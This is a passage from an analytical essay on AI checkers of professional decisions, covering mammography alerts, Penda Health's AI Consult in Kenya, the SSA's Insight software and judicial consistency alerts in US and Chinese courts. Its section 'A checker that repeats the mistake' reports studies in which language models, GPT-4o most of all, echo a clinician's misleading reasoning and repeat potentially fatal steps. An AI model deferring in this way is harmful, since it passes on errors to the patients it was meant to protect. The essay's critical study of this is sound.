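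This comparison is probably too favourable to the software. Radiologists who saw the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully. In the control group, radiologists read without the software and found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it had scored as normal, or one per 4,300. At that rate, they would have found 36 cancers among such scans in the AI group instead of 20. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the gap is only just statistically significant, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so it may have another cause.

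Radiologists might have found some of the 204 cancers without the alerts, although according to the study they would have missed them all. An alert goes to one radiologist, and her colleague might have found the same scan suspicious, which would have been enough to bring it to the joint meeting. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. The table leaves out any cancer that both the radiologists and the software missed. Only later diagnoses will reveal these, and the researchers plan to look for them two to three years after screening.

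In the published results, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The group screened with the software also had slightly fewer recalls. These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose which program to use. Some read the tagged scans with Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because the other program could enlarge all four images of a scan at once. The control group therefore received more than its share of suspicious scans, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis.

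Before the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. After it, recalls were 37.4 against 38.3. The claim that the software finds more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment, which held up when the researchers tested it in several ways. The adjusted gain is one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but the alerts account for at most 0.8 per 1,000, even assuming that no second radiologist would have caught any of those cancers. This difference is well within the margin of error. More than half of the adjusted gain was in situ cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

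### An extra reader in Hungary

Running software on scans that two radiologists have already read can show whether it catches what they missed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how four Hungarian screening sites did this with software called Mia after their normal double reading. If Mia flagged a scan that both radiologists had cleared, another experienced radiologist looked at it with the suspicious area marked and decided whether to recall the woman. Kheiron, which makes Mia, employed several of the authors.

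Across 25,065 screenings, the extra check found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. Two radiologists had already missed every one of those cancers, so they are clearer evidence than the 204 cancers in PRAIM, but each one took far more work to find. The researchers also simulated a stricter threshold, at which the software would have flagged about a third as many scans.

| | PRAIM alerts | Hungary, threshold used | Hungary, stricter threshold (simulated) |
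|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with an alert or flag | 2,233 (0.9%) | 2,210 (8.8%) | 731 (2.9%) |
| Women recalled | 541 | 70 | 38 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 24 | 21 |
| Alerts or flags per cancer | 11 | 92 | 35 |

The looser threshold found three more cancers than the stricter one would have, but it required 1,479 more reviews, or about 490 per additional cancer. If a review takes five minutes, that is around 41 hours of a senior radiologist's time for each additional cancer. The overall average was only 92 reviews per cancer because most of the cancers were among the scans with the highest scores. A clinic choosing a threshold should look at how many cancers reviewers find in the few hundred lowest-scoring alerts, rather than at the average.

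The two systems also differ in who receives the alert. In Germany, the radiologist who has just judged the scan normal has to reconsider her own verdict, while in Hungary a colleague with no earlier verdict to defend reviews the scan. Neither study compared the two arrangements. The Hungarian radiologists recalled only 3% of the women whose scans the software flagged, but those scans were much less suspicious than the ones flagged in Germany.

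### AI Consult in Nairobi

A mammogram leads to one main decision, and the software analyzes the same image that the radiologist reads. In an ordinary consultation, a clinician makes several decisions within a few minutes, and the only information a program has is what she types.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training instead of a full medical degree. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the officer's electronic notes. An early version gave feedback only when officers asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The later version runs automatically whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell offers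 a comment that the officer may open or ignore. If the concern is serious, a red window appears. The officer must acknowledge it before going on, but she can keep her original decision.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow message advising her to check his heart because his recorded heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

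The timing of the check mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was embarrassing. Speed mattered for the same reason, so Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that reason at more length, and rebuilt the software so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average.

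*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly assigned half of the officers in each clinic to use the tool, so the design is close to that of a randomized trial, although the paper describes it as a quality improvement study. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

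The published figures imply that the share of visits in which reviewers found a serious treatment error fell from about 57% to 49% with the tool. These high rates may reflect the reviewers' judgments as much as the officers' treatment, because two reviewers rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

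A more basic problem is that the reviewers judged officers' notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more complete ones, for example by showing a red alert when vital signs are missing. An officer who examined a child properly but wrote little down could therefore look more careful with the tool, even if the child received the same care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

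### The trial with patients' outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a trial began in the same network to find out whether patients did better with AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or hospital care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

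Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for instance, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjusting is appropriate if some clinics have sicker patients, but the confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have lowered the odds of failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the AI group had slightly more failures.

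The notes improved again. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents. But officers with the tool were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, and they gave antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as before.

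The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 49.4% as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. If it approved of every case where the officer followed the advice in full, it approved of only about one in nine of the others.

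### Why better advice did not show up in outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a plausible benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen messages.

If clinicians' errors cause half of all treatment failures and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, failures among 4,700 patients would fall from 94 to about 88. But two groups of that size can easily differ by 27 failures by chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to show a meaningful difference.

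Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. Most of the patients had infections, many of which clear up whether or not the prescription was right. Untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years, so failing to diagnose it would rarely count as a failure by day 14.

Officers often followed only part of an alert's advice, which must have reduced any benefit. In the earlier study, Penda gave officers a month to get used to the tool before coaching them to act on the alerts. During that month, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% and could have been due to chance. It rose to 12.7% once the coaching began. The trial added no incentives to use the tool because it was meant to show what happens in routine care. It may therefore have tested a weaker version of the intervention, though some officers had presumably been coached shortly before.

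That overlap could also have made the two groups more alike. The trial began so soon after the earlier study in the same clinics that some control officers had probably been using AI Consult until the week before, and they may have learned from it.

Advice can be safe and appropriate without being important. For example, adding a missing temperature to the record may leave the patient no better off. The panel's ratings don't show how many of the 1,000 alerts would have changed what happened to the patient. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which fits the evidence. Neither the result nor the better notes settle whether the tool helps patients.

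### Too many alerts

People who see many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss the important ones too. This is called alert fatigue, and hospitals knew about it long before language models. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety warnings in prescribing software. In a 2017 American study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Not every override is a sign of fatigue, since many of these warnings concern risks the doctor has already considered.

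In PRAIM, an alert appeared on fewer than one scan in a hundred. In 45% of visits at the start of the Penda study, the tool's first assessment of at least one part of the visit was red. Officers seem to have ignored most of these alerts at first. In 35% to 40% of visits, a red alert was still unresolved at the end, about the same share as in the control group, where the software recorded alerts but didn't show them to anyone.

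Penda then showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and experienced users coached them every week. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the control group. The software had also become faster by then, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop. The officers who ignored the most alerts improved least, and towards the end they were getting worse again.

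Penda also reduced the number of alerts. In early tests, red windows kept appearing because officers had left out parts of the patient's history. It was often reasonable to ask about these details, but officers working at that pace could not have recorded them all, so Penda relaxed the standard. A programming fault caused many other alerts, because acknowledging one alert triggered a new check of notes the officer was still writing.

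### When doctors dismiss a correct alert

Doctors may also have good reasons to reject an alert that later proves right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old scans from 45,602 women in London to simulate replacing the second human reader with Google's software. Pairs drawn from 22 readers settled disagreements between the first reader and the software, as they would in a clinic. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer in the next 39 months, so they could identify the correct alerts that readers overruled.

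There were 93 of these, mostly for cancers that doctors had originally found only between screenings or at the next one. Experts had marked where the tumour was for 84 of them. The software had marked only the tumour in 24 cases and had not marked it correctly in 36. A reader who examines a mark on healthy tissue and sees nothing wrong there is behaving sensibly, even if the woman has a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

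Settling disagreements this way prevented many false alarms. If clinics had recalled every woman whom the first reader or the software flagged, specificity would have been 88.2% instead of 96.8%, and there would have been about 3,900 more needless recalls. Clinics would also have recalled 117 more women who had cancer or developed it later. The readers therefore avoided roughly 33 needless recalls for each cancer they passed over. A clinic that considered a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm might think the readers dismissed too many flags. But some of those tumours were probably too small for any follow-up test to find at the time, which would make the readers' decisions look better.

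A doctor who dismisses an AI's alert leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can ask for. In Britain and the United States, a negligence case depends broadly on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have, so a wrong decision is not negligent in itself. Jurors may find that distinction hard to apply once they know that a program spotted what the doctor missed. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and about 73% did so when an AI had detected the bleed. When the researchers also told people how often the AI raised false alarms, the figure fell to about 49%. The participants read a short description rather than hearing expert witnesses at a trial, but the direction of the results is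 believable.

Fear of such cases could lead doctors to accept every alert. During routine use in the Hungarian clinics, recalling every woman whose scan the software flagged would have almost doubled the recall rate, from 7.7% to 15.1%. The hospital can reduce the pressure by asking for a brief reason when a doctor rejects an alert, and by sending rejected alerts above a certain score to a colleague. It should also record how often its alerts are wrong, because a doctor who can show that ten out of eleven are false alarms can much more easily justify dismissing one.

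The hospital's responsibility is easier to overlook. If it sets the alert threshold so low that doctors see dozens of useless alerts a day, one of them is likely to dismiss a correct alert, but the log will contain only that doctor's name. The doctor is then blamed, like the operators in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones*.

### A checker that repeats the mistake

A program can't catch a doctor's mistake if it makes the same one. A trial by Everett and colleagues showed that a language model may repeat a doctor's opinion when shown it. The doctor's notes also leave out whatever she failed to notice, so a program that relies on them may miss it too.

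In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulations with 61 difficult published cases. They asked 21 versions of language models for possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case description alone and then with a clinician's reasoning added. In one condition, that reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended some harmful steps. They still instructed the models to do their own analysis.

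With the misleading reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, had the largest drop, at 29.8 points. It also repeated 78% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal. Some newer models did much better. One version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop in diagnostic accuracy and repeated 11% of the potentially fatal steps.

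These results may not carry over directly to AI Consult. Lopez and colleagues asked the models for their own opinion, whereas Penda instructs the model to look for faults in the officer's work and gives it examples of serious ones. The cases were also unusually hard, while a clinic in Nairobi mostly sees infections. But the simulations show a weakness that the Penda trial could not have detected, because the panel reviewed the red alerts that appeared but did not look for missing ones. When the officer's diagnosis misleads the model, she sees a green tick, which may make her more confident in a mistake.

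As one remedy, Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times on the same case and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, the models then repeated 5% of potentially fatal steps, down from 32%. Stating in the instructions that the clinician was uncertain also helped. Running a model 20 times costs more and might take too long for a busy clinic, although AI Consult costs only 4 cents per patient, so some extra expense may be affordable. A simpler precaution would be to have the model list possible diagnoses from the symptoms and test results before it receives the officer's diagnosis, and then compare the two. That would not help if the officer had not recorded the key symptom.

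### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a program may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Agweyu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

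A fall of six percentage points is large for such a short period, and all the doctors were highly experienced. But the study only compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed. The result justifies looking for the same effect elsewhere, but it does not establish how much skill doctors lose or whether they recover it.

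The colonoscopy software also marks growths while the doctor is still looking, so she can come to depend on the marks to direct her attention. If a checker responds only after she has decided, she has a reason to keep looking for herself. She may also learn from its feedback. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group over the study, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group. Officers had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the alert appeared. Part of the fall may have occurred because they learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red assessment. Nobody tested how they worked after losing access to the tool.

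A safety net can still make people careless. A radiologist who knows that the software will probably catch a missed tumour may spend a few seconds less on each scan. PRAIM did not measure whether this happened. But because she gives her verdict before any alert appears, the clinic already has a record of how well she reads without help. It could track the share of high-scoring scans that she finds suspicious on her own. If that share fell from one year to the next while the scores and the patients stayed the same, that would be a warning that she was relying more on the software.

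## How can AI check judges' decisions?

When software disagrees with a radiologist about a mammogram, a biopsy can show which was right. Few court rulings have an outcome that can show whether they were correct. If a judge sends a burglar to prison for three years, nothing that happens later will show that two years would have been correct. Bail decisions come closest to having such an outcome, but even there researchers can only estimate how well a judge predicts. An appeal court may overturn a ruling, but its decision is also a judgement, and most rulings never reach an appeal court.

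A program that checks judges therefore has to compare a ruling with something other than the truth. It can look for slips, such as a decision that contradicts itself. It can look for inconsistency, where the result depends on which judge hears the case. Or it can look for departures from a norm that a court or government has set.

### Slips in disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability. It receives about 2.2 million claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). People whose claims it refuses can ask for a hearing before one of its roughly 1,500 administrative law judges. If they lose again, they can go to the agency's Appeals Council, which may send the case back to the judge. An internal review found errors or other inadequacies in 22% of the judges'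 decisions in 2011, according to a Senate statement reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Opening Statement at PSI Hearing on Social Security Disability Programs*.

The agency's Insight software checks the text of a decision for about 30 kinds of problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), it extracts the findings and reasons from the text, adds facts from the agency's records, and then applies fixed rules and trained models. For example, if a decision relies on a regulation for older workers, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. The task is manageable because judges must answer up to five questions in a set order: whether the claimant is working, whether she has a severe impairment, whether it matches one on an official list, whether she can still do her old job, and whether she can do any other.

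Suppose a draft decision states that a woman can lift no more than ten pounds but can return to her job packing crates. Software can detect the contradiction but cannot determine which statement is wrong. The writer could resolve it by changing the conclusion about her job, which may win her benefits, or by changing the finding about how much she can lift, which would not. Insight flags the issue and links to the relevant policy but does not recommend a correction, leaving that choice to staff.

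Decision writers, who draft rulings on the judges' instructions, run Insight on drafts before a judge signs them. Analysts who work for the Appeals Council run it on rulings already issued. The better evidence is about the analysts and comes from an audit, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019). In about 50,000 cases over five months, analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Senior staff returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the others, and the users' cases took nearly five fewer days.

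Analysts chose whether to use Insight, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to use it. A higher count of errors also does not prove that the extra ones were real. A second internal study offers some reassurance, as it found that two of the flags were right more than 86% of the time. That is far better than the German breast-screening software, where about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, though a misapplied rule is presumably easier to find than a tumour. The 86% figure does not count errors that Insight missed, and one user told the auditors of a decision with several legal errors and no flags.

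Nobody knows whether Insight improved the judges' decisions. The agency hoped that fewer cases would come back from the Appeals Council, but it did not compare decisions written with and without the software, so the auditors could not tell whether this happened. The agency later said that Insight could not guarantee a reduction. The rollout also made a reduction unlikely, because the agency first required writers to use Insight only for decisions fully in the claimant's favour, and people who win everything they ask for rarely appeal. In 2014 and 2015 the agency itself reviewed only 1.6% of such decisions before paying.

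Of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey, 74% found the flags useful. Among the appeals staff, 75 said Insight made them faster and 15 said it made them slower, while 7 of the hearing-office staff said it made them faster and 16 said slower. One user explained that Insight gave most of its feedback after a draft was finished, so acting on it meant rewriting. Penda's clinics in Nairobi had a similar problem with alerts that arrived after the officer had explained the plan to the patient.

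The agency had spent $3.4 million on Insight by the time of the audit. That is roughly what 13 successful claimants receive over their lifetimes, at around $270,000 each, so the software would not have to correct many decisions to be worth its cost. A randomised trial among decision writers would have been cheap by comparison. Yet in 2022 Glaze and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the project, still described formal evaluation as limited. Insight was in use at both levels in 2025. The agency also plans software to flag problems in the reasoning of disability decisions, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

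Inadvertent errors suit this kind of checking because judges have little reason to defend them. Telling a judge that she has skipped a step is much less contentious than telling her that her decision is unfair. Nearly all the errors the appeals staff found were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result but occasionally did not.

### Can a language model check the substance?

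A ruling can be wrong even if it contains no careless mistakes. Language models might detect more errors because they can read the evidence and arguments as well as the form of the decision, but research so far is limited.

One way to test whether AI can check judges' decisions is to have it predict which rulings an appeal court will change. In *AppealCase* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues collected 10,000 Chinese civil cases with both the trial and appeal rulings, and tested 20 models. None reached an F1 score of 50% in predicting changes. (F1 combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its predicted changes that are real.) Newer models may do better, but part of the task may be impossible because some appeals succeed on new evidence that nobody could foresee from the first ruling.

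Models may also have different weaknesses from judges. In a 2025 experiment, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked GPT-4o to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the reverse was true of the judges. Such a model could be useful for flagging decisions in which a judge had stretched the law for a sympathetic defendant, but it might also flag decisions that departed from precedent for good reason. The experiment used only one simulated case, so it cannot show which would happen more often.

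### Noise between judges

A checker can ask whether another judge would have made the same ruling, without deciding whether the ruling is correct. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. It recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same cases to several people who do the same job, without letting them confer, and measures how far apart their answers are. At one insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times what most people expected.

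*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, 2021) describes an audit of this kind from 1981. Researchers asked 208 federal judges to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average. According to UChicago News, all the judges agreed on a prison sentence in only three of the 16 cases.

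Some of this variation exists because certain judges are harsher than others across the board. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, warns that the largest source of noise is a less obvious one. Two judges can be equally harsh on average and still disagree about whom to be harsh on, if one is severe with fraudsters and the other with robbers. In the 1981 data, each kind of variation had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and they combine as

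√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years.

If every judge corrected perfectly for being too harsh or too lenient overall, the spread in sentences would fall only from 3.4 years to 2.4. A table ranking judges by their average sentence is the easiest check to build, but it would miss the remaining spread.

Early-career judges in Poland gave widely varying sentences for identical cases in an exam, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology. They spent up to 390 minutes on one sentencing task, and their careers depended on the result. *Noise in judicial decision-making*, by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett, uses the exam to address the objection that judges might take more care over a real offender than over a paragraph about an invented one. Long practice might narrow the differences, so the finding is less certain for experienced judges.

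Records of real cases show inconsistency too. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated in 1999 that the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by 4.9 months before the United States introduced binding sentencing guidelines, and by 3.9 months in the first years afterwards. These gaps are small compared with the 1981 figure, partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out when judges' averages are compared. The guidelines reduced the noise, but many judges complained that they also prevented sensible exceptions.

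Asylum decisions vary much more. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Disability judges' grant rates once ranged from 10% to 90%. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that the Social Security Administration has used data analysis to help narrow these differences, but that some remain.

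### When the judge's name predicts the ruling

A ruling that someone can predict from the judge's name before anyone hears the evidence is a warning sign. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues reported in 2017 that a model could predict American asylum decisions with about 80% accuracy on the day a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality.

To show a problem, we need to measure how much knowing the judge's name improves a prediction, because high accuracy alone is not enough. If every judge refused 80% of applicants, always guessing "refused" would be right 80% of the time, and knowing the judge's name would not help. Suppose the two Miami judges heard equal numbers of Colombian cases. Someone who did not know which judge had a case would do best to always guess "refused", and would be right about 54% of the time. Someone who knew would guess "refused" for the first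 judge and "granted" for the second, and would be right about 92% of the time.

As in the bail studies, the comparison works only if the judges receive similar cases. Even then, it can show that the system is faulty but not which rulings are wrong. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman says that nobody can find noise in a single judgement, because it exists only as a pattern across many. The Miami figures do not show whether the right rate was 5%, 88% or something in between, and any particular refusal by the stricter judge may have been correct. A court could still use them to estimate how likely each of its judges would be to grant a new application, and assign two judges to the cases where the estimates are furthest apart. This would devote the extra time to the cases where the choice of judge matters most, without telling any judge what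 to decide.

### An alert for distance from the average

Software that warns a judge whenever her decision is far from what colleagues usually do can miss a mistake that most of them make. Suppose ten judges in one court each sentence ten thieves in very similar cases. All the thieves returned the goods, and a new law has halved the sentence for those who do, so the correct sentence is 12 months. Nine judges have overlooked the change and give 24 months, while the tenth gives 12. The court's software sends an alert when a sentence is more than six months from the court's average, which is 22.8 months. It therefore alerts only the tenth judge, who applied the law correctly.

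| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in each case | 24 months | 12 months |
| Distance from the court's average | 1.2 months | 10.8 months |
| Alert | Never | Every time |
| Distance from the correct sentence | 12 months | None |

If Judge B gives in, the court becomes perfectly consistent, and the number of wrong sentences rises from 90 to 100. The software will then include her new sentences in its average, so the next judge who reads the law correctly will look even more unusual.

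The book's authors use a formula that shows what has gone wrong. When people measure error by its square,

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the distance between the average decision and the correct one, and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions. Before the alerts, the court's error is 10.8² + 3.6², or about 130. Afterwards it is 12² + 0², or 144. If all ten judges had moved to the average of 22.8 months, the error would have fallen to about 117, because the noise would have gone and the bias would have stayed the same. But an alert puts pressure only on the outlier, and when she moves, the average moves with her.

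If the correct sentence were 24 months, the alert would be right, but Judge B would see the same numbers on her screen, so the software can't distinguish the two situations. A court that wanted to find out could send a panel of colleagues one of Judge B's cases and one of Judge A's, with the reasons for each sentence. Judge B would cite the new law in her reasons. If the court alerts only Judge B and asks only her to explain her sentences, it assumes that the majority is right.

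### Alerts and supervision in Chinese courts

China has gone furthest in using software to hold judges to a norm. Its courts handle millions of cases a year, and the Communist Party expects them to protect social stability as well as apply the law. Before the software, according to *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023), court leaders approved judgments before they took effect, often gave judges oral instructions, and had many opportunities for corruption. Reforms from 2014 onwards let the judge who heard a case decide it, made that judge accountable for the decision for life, and required leaders to record any intervention.

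The reforms created new problems. Judges resisted supervision, leaders feared that any contact with a judge would count as illegal interference, and courts more often decided similar cases differently. Leaders still had a duty to supervise four types of case: group disputes that might affect social stability, difficult cases with a large impact on society, cases that might conflict with an earlier ruling, and cases in which someone had accused the judge of misconduct. But court staff had no reliable way to identify these cases.

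Papagianneas studied two platforms that the judiciary presents as models, one at the high court of Jiangxi province and the other at an intermediate court in the city of Yibin. Both scan each new case file and notify a court leader if they classify it as one of the four types. In Yibin the leader must respond by choosing from a fixed list of measures, such as reading the file, attending the hearing or asking for a report, and the platform records any failure to respond. If he disagrees with the judge, he cannot change her ruling himself but must refer the case to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee. The Yibin platform can also freeze a case when a judge misses a deadline, until she has reported to a leader and he has reviewed it. The Jiangxi platform checks for procedural errors at 41 points.

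These notices have little to do with whether a ruling is likely to be wrong. A wage claim by 200 workers may be legally simple but still qualify for one because the workers might protest. In Yibin, a case can also qualify because one party is a government department of the same rank as the court. Papagianneas argues that the platforms are meant to protect judges' independence in ordinary cases while keeping a controlled way for the party-state to intervene in the others.

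Other systems examine the content of a ruling. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes two of them, based on fieldwork and court documents. One requires judges to search for similar cases before they rule, and flags rulings that depart from the results. The other alerts the judge when a draft diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some versions propose a correction. The judge must justify the divergence to the court's leadership before she can proceed. Internal court authorities often decide which cases count as similar, which gives them a great deal of influence over which rulings look like departures. In the example of the ten judges, whoever chose the cases for comparison could make either sentence look abnormal.

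According to Luo, judges have adapted by starting from the recommended outcome and looking for precedents to support it. At one court in Jiangsu province where software drafts whole judgments, judges called the result "multiple-choice justice". This is better evidence of how judges behave than a court's own report, but Luo's summary does not include how often alerts appear or judges yield to them.

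In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin describe Shanghai's "206" system, which uses more than 50 variables to find similar criminal cases and recommend a sentence to prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing proposals when the system had helped to prepare them, and 65.6% of the others. Wu and Lin think the system makes sentencing more consistent. The figures fit that view, but there are other possible explanations for the gap. A system trained on past verdicts ought to be good at predicting what judges will accept, whether or not those verdicts were fair, and prosecutors may have used it more in routine cases. Wu and Lin also report that prosecutors find it very hard to depart from a recommended sentence once they have seen it. They add that defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecution is using it.

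### How far the claims exceed the use

Chinese courts describe their platforms as an "iron cage" that no judge or leader can escape. Papagianneas bases his account of the platforms mainly on reports that court officials wrote for other officials, and says that these show what the judiciary wants but give no evidence of how the platforms affect judges. Even these officials admit to problems. Some local courts in Jiangxi hardly used the platform. When a higher court changed a ruling, the platform invited the trial judge to reply, but trial judges were reluctant to object, and the higher judges disliked it when they did.

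The formal rules are also milder than the descriptions suggest. In guidance issued in 2020, the Supreme People's Court required judges to search for similar cases only in certain situations, such as when the law is unclear or a court leader asks for a search. In 2022 it said that judges may use AI output only as a reference and may stop using it at any time. These rules may not protect a judge from pressure if her superiors can see that she ignored an alert and can influence her promotion. The pressure probably varies widely between courts, and nobody seems to have measured it.

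### Equal treatment and independence

These systems have reasonable aims. Two people who commit the same offence should not receive very different sentences because they had different judges, and a judge who has taken a bribe may well produce a ruling that differs from those in similar cases. A permanent record also makes it harder for a court leader to pressure a judge by telephone. Papagianneas remarks that the Yibin platform monitors court leaders as well as judges.

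Deviation alerts are a weak defence against bribery. In the court with ten judges, the software does not flag sentences between about 17 and 29 months, so a corrupt judge could take a bribe to shorten a sentence by nearly a year without triggering an alert. The honest Judge B, meanwhile, triggers one every time. Some of the fall in improper interference also came before the platforms, or at least independently of them. Papagianneas reviews research that credits lifelong responsibility and the duty to record interventions, though it also finds that some leaders still avoid recording them.

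Conformity makes mistakes harder to correct. Courts often change their minds because one judge departs from the usual answer and her explanation convinces others. A judge who must defend each departure to her superiors before issuing her decision will depart less often, and her colleagues may never read the argument.

The effect of an alert depends largely on who receives it. Insight sends its flags to the staff who write or review a decision, who can reject them. American law also limits how far the agency can review an individual judge's decisions, which is one reason judges' grant rates stayed so far apart for so long. In the Chinese systems Luo describes, the judge's superiors learn of the divergence and she has to satisfy them. Wu and Lin suggest that judges form a first opinion before they consult the software, and that the defence be able to use it too. Both safeguards would suit any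 country. Courts could also keep alerts about the content of decisions away from anyone who decides on a judge's career.

### Who may compare named judges?

Outsiders can also check judges where the law allows it. In 2016 Michaël Benesty published an analysis of French deportation rulings which suggested that some judges rejected nearly every appeal while others rejected far fewer. In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. Glaze and colleagues describe this as criminalising judicial analytics, which is slightly too broad because researchers may still analyse rulings without identifying the judges.

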